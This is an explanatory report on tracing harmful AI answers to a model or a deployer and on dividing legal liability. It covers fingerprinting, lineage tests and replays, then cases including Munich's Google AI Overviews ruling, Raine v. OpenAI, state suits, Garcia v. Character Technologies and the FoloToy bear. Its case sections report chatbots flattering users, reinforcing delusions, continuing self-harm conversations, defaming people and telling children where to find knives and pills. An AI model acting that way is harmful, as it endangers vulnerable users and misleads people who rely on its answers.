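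API-TAIL also missed some substitutions. With ordinary user settings, it detected 69 per cent of hosts that swapped in the previous release of Qwen, a Chinese model, when an outside provider served that release. When the same release came from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected none. Its detection rate rose to only 7 per cent when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. This gap matters because an older release of the same model is a likely substitute. A positive result also applies to the endpoint as a whole, so it can expose a host that diverts one request in ten without showing which model answered a particular customer.

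### Catching silent updates

Companies can also change a model without changing its name. If M gave the dangerous dose in March and an expert tests it in June, the expert may be testing a different version. The remedy is to check the model regularly, starting before anything goes wrong.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes to a model behind an API. Some APIs return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and checks whether the average probabilities have shifted. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 at distinguishing 290 altered models from their originals, while Gao's test scored 0.670. The originals were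 all fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters. An hourly check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The team watched 189 real endpoints for more than four months. At six of the hosts, it detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. The method can show when an endpoint changed but not why, because new hardware can shift the probabilities just as a new model can. It is also unavailable for most services, since only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned the probabilities.

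### Tests of descent

The small firm that fine-tuned M on medical text may not have mentioned M when it posted the new model. Proving that the model came from M matters because a base model's weaknesses can pass to models fine-tuned from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to break a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed to break unrelated models. Descent from M is therefore a reason to look for an inherited flaw, but it does not prove that the flaw caused a particular answer.

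Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of a model's training data to test whether a suspect model was derived from it. Training leaves a stronger trace of late examples than of early ones, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the developer's training examples, then checks whether late examples score higher. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing a pattern this strong was at most about one in 100 million.

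A version of the test works from text alone, which is what the injured customer has. It needs a few hundred tokens if the developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times on reshuffled data, and several hundred thousand tokens otherwise. Both methods require the training order, so in practice only the developer, or someone it trusts with that information, can run the test.

Other tests compare the suspect model's answers directly with those of its supposed parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran one such test, designed by another team, on 160 genuine parent-child pairs and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It found 146 of the genuine pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. That is impressive for checking one named suspect but less so for searching a large model-sharing site, where the same error rate would produce about 100 false matches among 240,000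 unrelated models.

Most of these tests show that two models are related but not which came first, so the medical firm could claim that M's developer had copied from it. A test by Li and colleagues can usually settle this if the weights of both models and of a third relative are available. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to move a parent's weights in different directions. The children therefore lie in different directions from the parent, while the parent and one child lie in roughly the same direction from the other child. The test identified the parent correctly in 95.3 per cent of pairs.

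Li and colleagues took the correct answers from what uploaders had declared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so any false declarations would distort these rates. *modelDNA* (2026), another lineage tool, is meant to check such declarations, so it took its correct answers from the publishers' technical reports and release notes instead, which left only 15 suspect models.

Tracing is harder after distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers without copying any weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts distilled models as unrelated to their teachers because its test looks for inherited weights. That definition is sensible for a dispute about copied weights, but a model distilled from M could have learned the dangerous dose from M and still be counted as unrelated.

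The table sets out how the main obstacles affect each method.

| Method | Paraphrase | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Silent update | Undisclosed routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | Harder to find the original answer | Covers only models that the operator runs | New model's answers are in another operator's log | Misleading unless the log names the checkpoint | Misleading unless the log names the checkpoint |
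| Watermark | Weakens or removes it | Often destroys one trained into the weights | Traces may pass to the new model and mislead | Version usually unknown | Shows at most whose mark is present |
| Content credentials | Lost with the original file | New operator must add its own | New operator must add its own | Version often missing | True model often missing |
| Model fingerprint | No effect, unless the service rewrites answers | May blur the match | New model may resemble its teacher | Old fingerprints go out of date | May miss a small share of requests |
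| Equality test | No effect, unless the service rewrites answers | Often detected as a difference | Usually detected as a difference | Needs samples from before the update | Weakens the signal |
| Descent test | Weakens tests based on text | Usually survives | Tests of weights find no descent | Applies only to the version tested | May mix several models |

### Replaying the answer

Even if we know that M produced the answer through the pharmacy's account, the fault could be in M's training, the pharmacy's system prompt, a retrieved leaflet or a missing filter. The direct way to find out is to replay the request with one of these changed.

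An engineer starts with the logged conversation, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, settings and exact checkpoint, and runs it many times unchanged to see how often the dangerous dose appears. One run is not enough, because models usually pick words partly at random. Chauvin and colleagues note that even the underlying probabilities vary with the hardware and with the other requests the computer is handling. The engineer then changes one thing, such as replacing the leaflet with the correct one, and repeats the runs. If the dangerous dose appears in 30 per cent of the original runs and 1 per cent of the new ones, the wrong leaflet made a large difference. The engineer tests the prompt, the filter and the model in the same way, then combinations of them, since two faults may do damage only together.

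Detecting a rare harm takes a great many replays. If 3,000 replays produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

Outsiders can seldom do any of this because they lack the hidden prompt, the filter and often the checkpoint, which the company may have retired. Wang and colleagues compared whole channels, and they acknowledge that their controls cannot isolate every stage between the user's question and the answer. Open weights are the main exception, because someone who ran M at home and kept the files and settings can replay everything. However, that person may also be the one who left out the filter.

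Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, treats this as a problem of evidence. In Hilbert's example, a chatbot offered as a health service gives dangerous medical misinformation. The harm was plainly foreseeable, but the victim cannot trace it to a specific design decision. Hilbert would presume that the system was defective and let the company try to prove otherwise. (EU law also has rules on disclosing evidence and presumptions that help claimants.)

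### xAI's explanation of July 2025

In July 2025, after Grok's account on X had posted antisemitic replies, its developer xAI publicly attributed the behaviour to an update to code upstream of the Grok bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. One was blamed on a bad update and the other two on rogue employees.

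If xAI was right, restoring the old code would have stopped the replies, and customers who reached the same model through the API, without the faulty code, had less reason to worry. But the explanation doesn't show whether a better-trained model would have resisted the same instructions. Both could be true, and xAI could have tested both because it had the logs, the code and the model.

xAI also had an interest in blaming the code, because engineers can replace faulty code quickly, whereas a flaw in the model would affect every channel. The explanation may still be true, but outsiders had no way to check it by replay. Since xAI ran both the bot and the model, blaming the code did not shift responsibility to another company. If a separate deployer had written the code, xAI would have been accusing that deployer.

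### Dividing the cause between two safeguards

Even complete access would not always produce a single culprit. Suppose that M's developer was supposed to train it to refuse dangerous requests and the pharmacy chain was supposed to add a filter. Investigators replay a large sample of chats with each combination and get these invented results:

| Refusal training | Product filter | Harmful answers per 100,000 chats |
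|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | 40 |

Both safeguards were missing, so there were 40 harmful answers. The usual legal test is to compare this with what would have happened but for each omission. Restoring only the training would cut the number to 4, so the missing training accounts for 90 per cent of the harm. Restoring only the filter would cut it to 5, so the missing filter accounts for 87.5 per cent, and the two shares add up to 177.5 per cent.

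The arithmetic is correct, but it counts 32 of the 40 answers twice, because either the training or the filter would have stopped them. Of the other 8, the training would have stopped 4, the filter would have stopped 3, and neither would have stopped 1. The developer can therefore truthfully say that a filter would have caught nearly all of the answers (35), and the pharmacy can say the same about the training (36).

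The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids the double counting by averaging the increase in harm from each safeguard's failure across the two orders in which they can fail. If the training fails first, harmful answers rise from 1 to 5, an increase of 4. If it fails after the filter, they rise from 4 to 40, an increase of 36, so the average is 20. For the filter, the increases are 3 and 35, which average 19. The two shares add up to 39, the total extra harm from having neither safeguard. This method splits the 32 shared answers equally.

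Investigators need results for every combination to do this, because they can't safely work out one result from the others. The training alone lets through a tenth of the 40 harmful answers, and the filter alone an eighth. If the safeguards failed independently, the two together would let through one in 80, or 0.5 answers per 100,000 chats. The table shows twice that, 1 answer, which might happen if a question that gets past the training is also more likely to get past the filter. Hilbert warns against multiplying probabilities across layers, since each layer shapes the next.

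The 20 and 19 measure cause, not fault. They would be the same if the developer had secretly skipped training it had promised, or if it had warned the pharmacy in writing that M lacked the training and been ignored. Most people would blame the developer in the first case and mainly the pharmacy in the second. The figures also don't reflect how long each safeguard would take to add, even though leaving out a filter that takes a day to install is worse than leaving out training that would take a year. And the calculation assumes that both companies should have supplied their safeguards. If the contract had made the developer responsible for both, the whole 39 would be due to the developer's failure.

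Hilbert argues that courts have always divided shares by a rule rather than by precise probabilities. For instance, the American scheme for people exposed to radiation requires no more than an even chance that the radiation made the claimant ill. Where contributions cannot be separated, as with the 32 answers that either safeguard would have stopped, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability and leave the two companies to dispute the figures of 20 and 19 between themselves.

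## Who answers when the model's developer also runs the consumer product?

When someone asks about painkillers in the developer's own chat app, one company controls every layer of the system that produces the answer. It keeps the log, can change the product for every user within hours, and deals with the user directly.

When the developer also runs the consumer product, it matters much less how the blame is divided between safeguards, as in xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic replies. If M's refusal training and output filter both fail, the developer is responsible for all 39 extra harmful replies in the earlier example.

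The company has no supplier or business customer to blame, but the injured person still has to prove the claim. The company can also argue that users knew the risks, that this user misused the product, that the information came from other people's websites, that the law protects the answer as free speech, or that the AI acted on its own.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German case dealt with several of these defences at once. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete offered. The search produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes and displays with the search results. It began with "yes", described the company as known for dubious practices, and listed supposed subscription traps and name changes. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The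 software had confused the publisher with other businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court granted most of the interim injunction they had requested (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

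German law treats a search engine that only lists other people's pages as an "indirect interferer", which is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A "direct interferer" is liable for its own statements. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court treated Google as a direct interferer because its AI overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Some of the overview's claims appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google could influence the system and its algorithms. The court added that German judges have treated search engines leniently because people need them to use the internet, but people can manage without AI summaries.

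The court's most persuasive reason is that if Google were liable only for obvious falsehoods, victims of less obvious ones would have nobody to sue. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the false claims. The same reasoning applies to any chatbot that combines true sources into a false statement. Google told The Decoder, a technology news site, that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but on the court's findings, the overview in this case did not.

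Google also argued that sensible users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a false statement does not become lawful because a reader could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines, since many people read no further. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Users had to click on a three-dot menu to see more explanation. The court also observed that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

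The court therefore rejected an argument based on what users generally know about AI. It did not decide whether a prominent warning above the text would have helped Google. A company whose chatbot displays a permanent notice about mistakes has a somewhat better argument, although the point about usefulness applies there too.

The court held that Google could in principle rely on the constitutional right to free speech. But an opinion an algorithm generates does not express a conviction anyone at Google has formed, so the court treated the overview mainly as a business activity and gave the right less weight. This reasoning may not apply in the United States, where the constitution protects speech more strongly.

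Section 230, a 1996 US law, gives American companies another version of the third-party defence by shielding online services from liability for what other people post. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, think chatbot companies probably cannot use it, because their own systems create the text. They also write that chatbots "are being treated as products, not speech", but cite no ruling for this.

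The Munich decision is narrower than some headlines suggest. It orders Google to stop, which does not require proof of fault, and awards no damages. The court also suggested that a duty to check an overview might begin only when somebody complains, but left the point open because the publishers had complained. That possibility is hard to reconcile with its ruling that Google cannot use the notice-based protection for hosts and search engines.

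By mid-June, Google was preparing to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different laws. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore settle the principle in the Hamm case first.

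### The chatbot as the company's agent

Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal sided with the customer, and some legislatures have since barred this kind of defence.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) generalizes from such cases that the law should treat an AI as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for the inaccuracies of writers it hires and is bound by contracts its employees sign in its name. If companies were not responsible for what software does in the same jobs, they would have a reason to replace people with AI even where the AI made more mistakes. The argument does not require an AI to be a person or to have intentions. When a model's developer also runs the consumer app, it is the deployer too, so under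 this rule it is responsible for the output.

The best practical objection to liability is scale, because an employer can supervise a few writers, but software composes a new answer to every question. Google argued in Munich that liability could make AI in search impossible. It gave the court no evidence, and the court thought Google could at least compare each overview with its sources. Still, the concern is reasonable. Schneier combines an error rate of about 10 per cent with more than 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That assumes every search produces an overview, so the real number is lower, but even a tiny harmful fraction could mean a great many claims. Schneier would welcome a rule that forced Google to make harmful errors very rare. His essay gives the example of the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that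 falsely identified him as a sex offender.

The comparison with employees also leaves open which mistakes the developer should answer for. An employer is normally liable for an employee's mistake only if the employee was at fault, for example by failing to take reasonable care. A model cannot be careless in the ordinary sense, so a court still has to choose a standard. It could compare the model's answer with that of a competent human or the best available model, or it could require no fault at all. The human comparison works well for M, because a pharmacist who recommended twice the safe dose of a painkiller would clearly be negligent. It works less well for a companion that is available at every hour for months, because no profession offers that.

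### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of them about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Theirs was the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT, though Megan Garcia had already brought such a suit against an AI company (Fortune, 2025).

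Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are for unfair competition, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died.

The family's lawyer says that OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. This accusation concerns the model if the danger came from its training, but other allegations concern the product. According to Fortune, the suit claims that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length first. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports another claim that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.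 If the parents can prove this, they will have shown that a workable safeguard already existed, without having to explain the model's training.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors dating from several years before he used it. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company also argued he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of service.

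The argument about cause is more serious. Engineers can replay a chat to learn what would have changed an answer, but they can't learn that way how a different answer would have affected someone's life. A high number of referrals may be weak evidence about the later exchanges, because ChatGPT-4o's referrals tailed off in the long conversations that Kirgis and colleagues simulated.

Misuse is a weaker defence for a company that both develops the model and runs the consumer product. Product law generally excuses a manufacturer only for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen, and a company that lets teenagers use a chatbot can foresee that some will confide in it. A company that sees a user breaking its terms and continues the service will also have trouble using the breach as a defence. OpenAI's defence therefore depends heavily on whether its systems detected the danger.

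A company can hold chat logs without anyone there knowing what is in them. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In September 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept ignorance as a defence, a company would lose some legal protection by scanning chats for danger. VandeHei and Allen see a similar problem with public warnings, because the companies that warn most honestly about risks also create the most evidence that they foresaw them.

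The developer is not always the only company involved. In December, Fortune (2025) reported on a lawsuit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut that also names Microsoft. The suit alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If that is true, Microsoft shared some of OpenAI's control over the release.

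The families' cases in San Francisco were still undecided around the end of November 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another case, about two deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the dispute was over parallel state proceedings. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

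### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance. Its main accusation about the model is that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release and tested it for one week instead of months, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Much of the testing account comes from press reports and former employees, whom OpenAI's lawyers have yet to cross-examine in this case.

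Most of the other accusations are about the product. ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use details from past conversations, was on by default. The complaint alleges that age checks were inadequate or absent, that some features encouraged compulsive use, and that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also criticizes OpenAI for telling parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and for not mentioning, in the advertisements it cites, that the chatbot makes mistakes.

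On 14 October, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separate suits in their own courts, all under consumer protection law, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people in violence and suicide, all of which could come from the model's training or from the layers around it. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, as Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports. (California's suit against OpenAI concerns agents under test.)

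These suits partly avoid the problem of proving causation that the Raines face. Under the Florida statute, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, so on that count the state need not prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Each wilful violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The strict liability counts fit ChatGPT less well. They allege that it was defective when it left OpenAI's control, a test that comes from manufactured goods, but OpenAI still runs ChatGPT after users sign up and can change it at any time.

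OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. The company says its teenage version limits content about self-harm and violence, the app reminds people to take breaks, and teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. That average does little to answer the lawsuits, which are about the heaviest and most vulnerable users. OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry instead of for one company.

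### Is the fault in the app or in the model?

Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Limits on model development could affect every channel, while a ban on minors using ChatGPT would not affect a company that builds a homework assistant on OpenAI's API.

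The complaint itself often blurs this distinction. It describes GPT-4o as the model that introduced the memory feature, although memory is software that stores and retrieves notes and is not part of the model's weights. Separating the allegations shows how differently they would matter to a company that uses the same model through the API:

| Allegation | Where the fault would lie | Would API customers share it? |
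|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had too little safety testing (Florida) | Model, if better tests would have found a flaw | Yes, unless their own safeguards catch it |
| Answers were too flattering (Florida) | Training, system prompt or both | Only as far as training was the cause |
| Memory was on by default (Florida) | App | No, unless they add a similar feature |
| Age checks were inadequate (Florida) | App | No, but they need their own |
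| Conversations continued after systems detected danger (Raine) | Monitoring and app rules | Depends on who monitors the API |
| ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (Iowa) | Unknown without replays | Unknown |

When one company develops the model and runs the product, a verdict against it may not establish which of the two was defective. A jury could find that "ChatGPT" had a defective design without deciding whether the defect lay in the training, the memory or the lack of an age check. American courts generally let a later claimant rely on an earlier finding only if the earlier case actually decided the same issue and its outcome depended on that issue. Someone harmed by GPT-4o through another company's product might therefore have to prove the defect again. That person also could not assume that the fault was confined to the app, because Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o reinforced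 delusions more through the API than through the app.

A settlement would reveal even less. In August 2026, Meta ended a trial over teenage social media addiction with an $18 billion settlement and a promise of stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. If OpenAI settled in the same way, it could add age checks and change ChatGPT's memory without anyone establishing whether the model was at fault, and the companies that rent the model would have to find that out themselves.

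## Who answers when another company builds its product on an API?

A developer that runs its own chat app has no other company to blame. When a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on M through the API, each company can blame the other. The pharmacy can say that the developer trained the model that doubled the dose, and the developer can say that the pharmacy offered it to people who ask about tablets.

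The developer can retrain M, screen the questions and answers that pass through its servers, monitor accounts and cut off a customer. The pharmacy chooses the audience, writes the system prompt, supplies the documents that the assistant looks up, words the warnings and decides whether a pharmacist reviews the answers. It also chose M, and could switch to a rival's model. The developer could correct the dose in every product at once, while the pharmacy can only work around a flaw in the weights. Reed and colleagues point out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. (EU law requires some developers to inform the firms that build on their models.)

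A third company is involved if the pharmacy rents M through a cloud host. The host runs the computers, bills the pharmacy and may hold the logs. It can add filters and suspend the account, but it usually can't retrain the model. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its model-hosting service, that the models' developers cannot see their prompts. This protects the privacy of the pharmacy's customers, but it also means that only the host or the pharmacy, not M's developer, could spot a run of dangerous answers.

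### Air Canada's duty for its own chatbot

The deployer is the easier company to hold liable, as Air Canada found when it tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot's answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page it linked to said Air Canada did not give the discount after travel.

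In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot gave false information to a customer who reasonably relied on it, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

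The tribunal decided the case without knowing what kind of chatbot Air Canada used, because the airline gave it no information about that. The airline knew its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them, whoever wrote the software. The case is a modest precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. The conversation also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably did not use a large language model. No supplier took part in the case, so the tribunal did not consider whether one might share the liability.

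### What the contracts pass to the deployer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deal with that question in advance, through usage policies that restrict what customers may do and commercial terms that divide the financial risk. The companies revise both often, and the rules described below applied in late 2025.

OpenAI prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic required a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reached a consumer, and the product to disclose that it used AI. Google's Gemini API terms prohibited medical advice altogether. An AI pharmacy assistant that recommended doses with no pharmacist involved would probably have broken all three companies' rules. The developers left the review to the deployer and kept the power to monitor use and suspend accounts.

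The commercial terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. All three developers promised to protect paying customers against certain claims that a model or its output infringed intellectual property, but none of those promises covered a customer poisoned by a wrong dose. OpenAI's customers, in turn, had to indemnify it against claims about the applications they built. Anthropic and Google required customers to indemnify them against claims arising from breaches of their rules, among other things.

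OpenAI and Anthropic also capped most of their own liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the pharmacy pays M's developer €20,000 a year on similar terms, and a court orders the pharmacy to pay an injured customer €100,000. Even if the pharmacy proved that the developer had broken the contract, it would recover at most €20,000 and bear the other €80,000.

A contract generally binds only the parties that made it, so the injured customer can still sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law. The developer cannot defeat that claim with a clause in which the pharmacy accepted responsibility. It can only use the clause to recover its losses from the pharmacy afterwards, which doesn't help if the pharmacy is bankrupt.

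The contract may still matter as evidence. If the developer banned unsupervised medical advice and the pharmacy offered it anyway, the pharmacy looks careless. But the ban also shows that the developer knew of the danger, and a court may give the developer little credit for a rule it made no effort to enforce.

### When the model is a component

American product law has long dealt with companies that supply parts for other companies' products. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), sets out the component-part doctrine, which makes a supplier liable in either of two situations:

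- The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

If the model M doubles the dose regardless of the pharmacy's system prompt, M is a defective component. If M is sound, but the developer's engineers help the pharmacy connect it to a database of leaflets and the finished assistant confuses two tablet strengths, the developer may be liable for its share in the integration. If the pharmacy did that work alone, the developer has a good defence.

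Helping a customer a little does not make a supplier liable for the customer's product. The Florida court contrasted its case with an earlier one in which a manufacturer had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. Even that was not substantial participation, because most components are designed to work inside a finished product. By that standard, a developer that publishes instructions for its API and answers technical questions is probably not liable for the result. A developer that sends staff to fine-tune M on the pharmacy's own records comes much closer to being liable.

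It is also difficult to decide when a general model is defective. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model isn't trained for one defined task, so testers have no clear standard to judge it against. Tests of general abilities often reveal little about how it will perform in a particular job. For example, an explanation of a sexual fetish might be a good answer for an adult novelist but completely inappropriate from a toy teddy bear. In such cases the claimant has to rely on the supplier's role in integrating the model into the product, and an ordinary API developer has little involvement in that.

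Developers could also argue that M is more like a raw material. Under the official commentary on the American rule, sand, gravel and kerosene cannot be defectively designed, because the design decisions belong to whoever uses them. But a developer makes many design decisions before it sells access to M, such as training it to hold a conversation, refuse some requests and sound helpful. And a doubled dose is wrong in every product, so the developer can hardly say that the pharmacy's choices made it dangerous.

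### Could the developer have foreseen the harm?

In a negligence case, a developer can argue that it could not have foreseen harm in a distant use. The argument has some force, because one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues emphasise that these uses carry quite different risks. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's 2020 view that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its answer.

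However, liability does not usually depend on whether a company could have predicted the exact mistake. Under the Florida rule applied in *Garcia*, a company owes a duty of care if its activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and it is in a position to control that risk. M's developer may not know why the model doubles the dose of one painkiller, but it can foresee that people will ask a general chatbot about medicines and that some answers will be wrong, especially if its own policy mentions medical advice. The developer has a better excuse if a brewery uses M to time the rinsing of its tanks and a mistake burns a worker.

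As with a consumer app, the developer also keeps some control after the sale. Once somebody reports the dangerous dose, the developer can foresee a repeat and can filter the answer or suspend the customer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American case on whether a supplier is liable for another company's chatbot concerns the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about ten months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

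Google did not run the app. According to Garcia's complaint, the founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started Character Technologies, which began using Google's cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehired both founders.

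On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the component-part claim against Google. The court said Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The court held that these allegations supported a claim of substantial participation. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led Sewell to read too much into its words once it was part of the app.

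The court also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge, so it is not enough that Google should have known. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. The claim also requires substantial assistance, which excludes routine business services. The court distinguished Google from Twitter in an earlier Supreme Court case because anyone could use Twitter, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to the start-up's needs. A cloud host that rents M to the pharmacy on standard terms would have a much better defence.

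Another part of the ruling may help developers that sell access through an API. The court treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. In an API product, the deployer makes many of those design choices, while the model supplies most of the words. The distinction does not fully protect developers, because the court counted the characters' human mannerisms as a design choice, and a developer can train those into a model.

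Google disputed the whole account, saying it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No jury ruled on the dispute. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

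The ruling therefore establishes only that Google could be liable if Garcia's allegations are true. It is also an imperfect guide to an ordinary API contract. M's developer supplied the pharmacy with a model, which Google denied doing. But a developer whose customer signed up online with a credit card played a much smaller part in the product than Google allegedly did in Character.AI. The pharmacy's customer would have a better chance of winning by proving that M itself was defective.

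### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear, is a test case for this division of responsibility in an ordinary API product. The Singapore company FoloToy sold it with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default model and let owners choose other models on a website. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear and published the results in November 2025 in Murray, Cross and colleagues' *Trouble in Toyland 2025*.

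With GPT-4o, the bear told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also suggested asking an adult. In short conversations, it usually gave a little information about adult subjects and then tried to move on. In longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual fetishes in detail and introduced sexual topics the testers had not mentioned. When the testers switched to Mistral Large, a French company's model, the bear explained step by step how to light a match.

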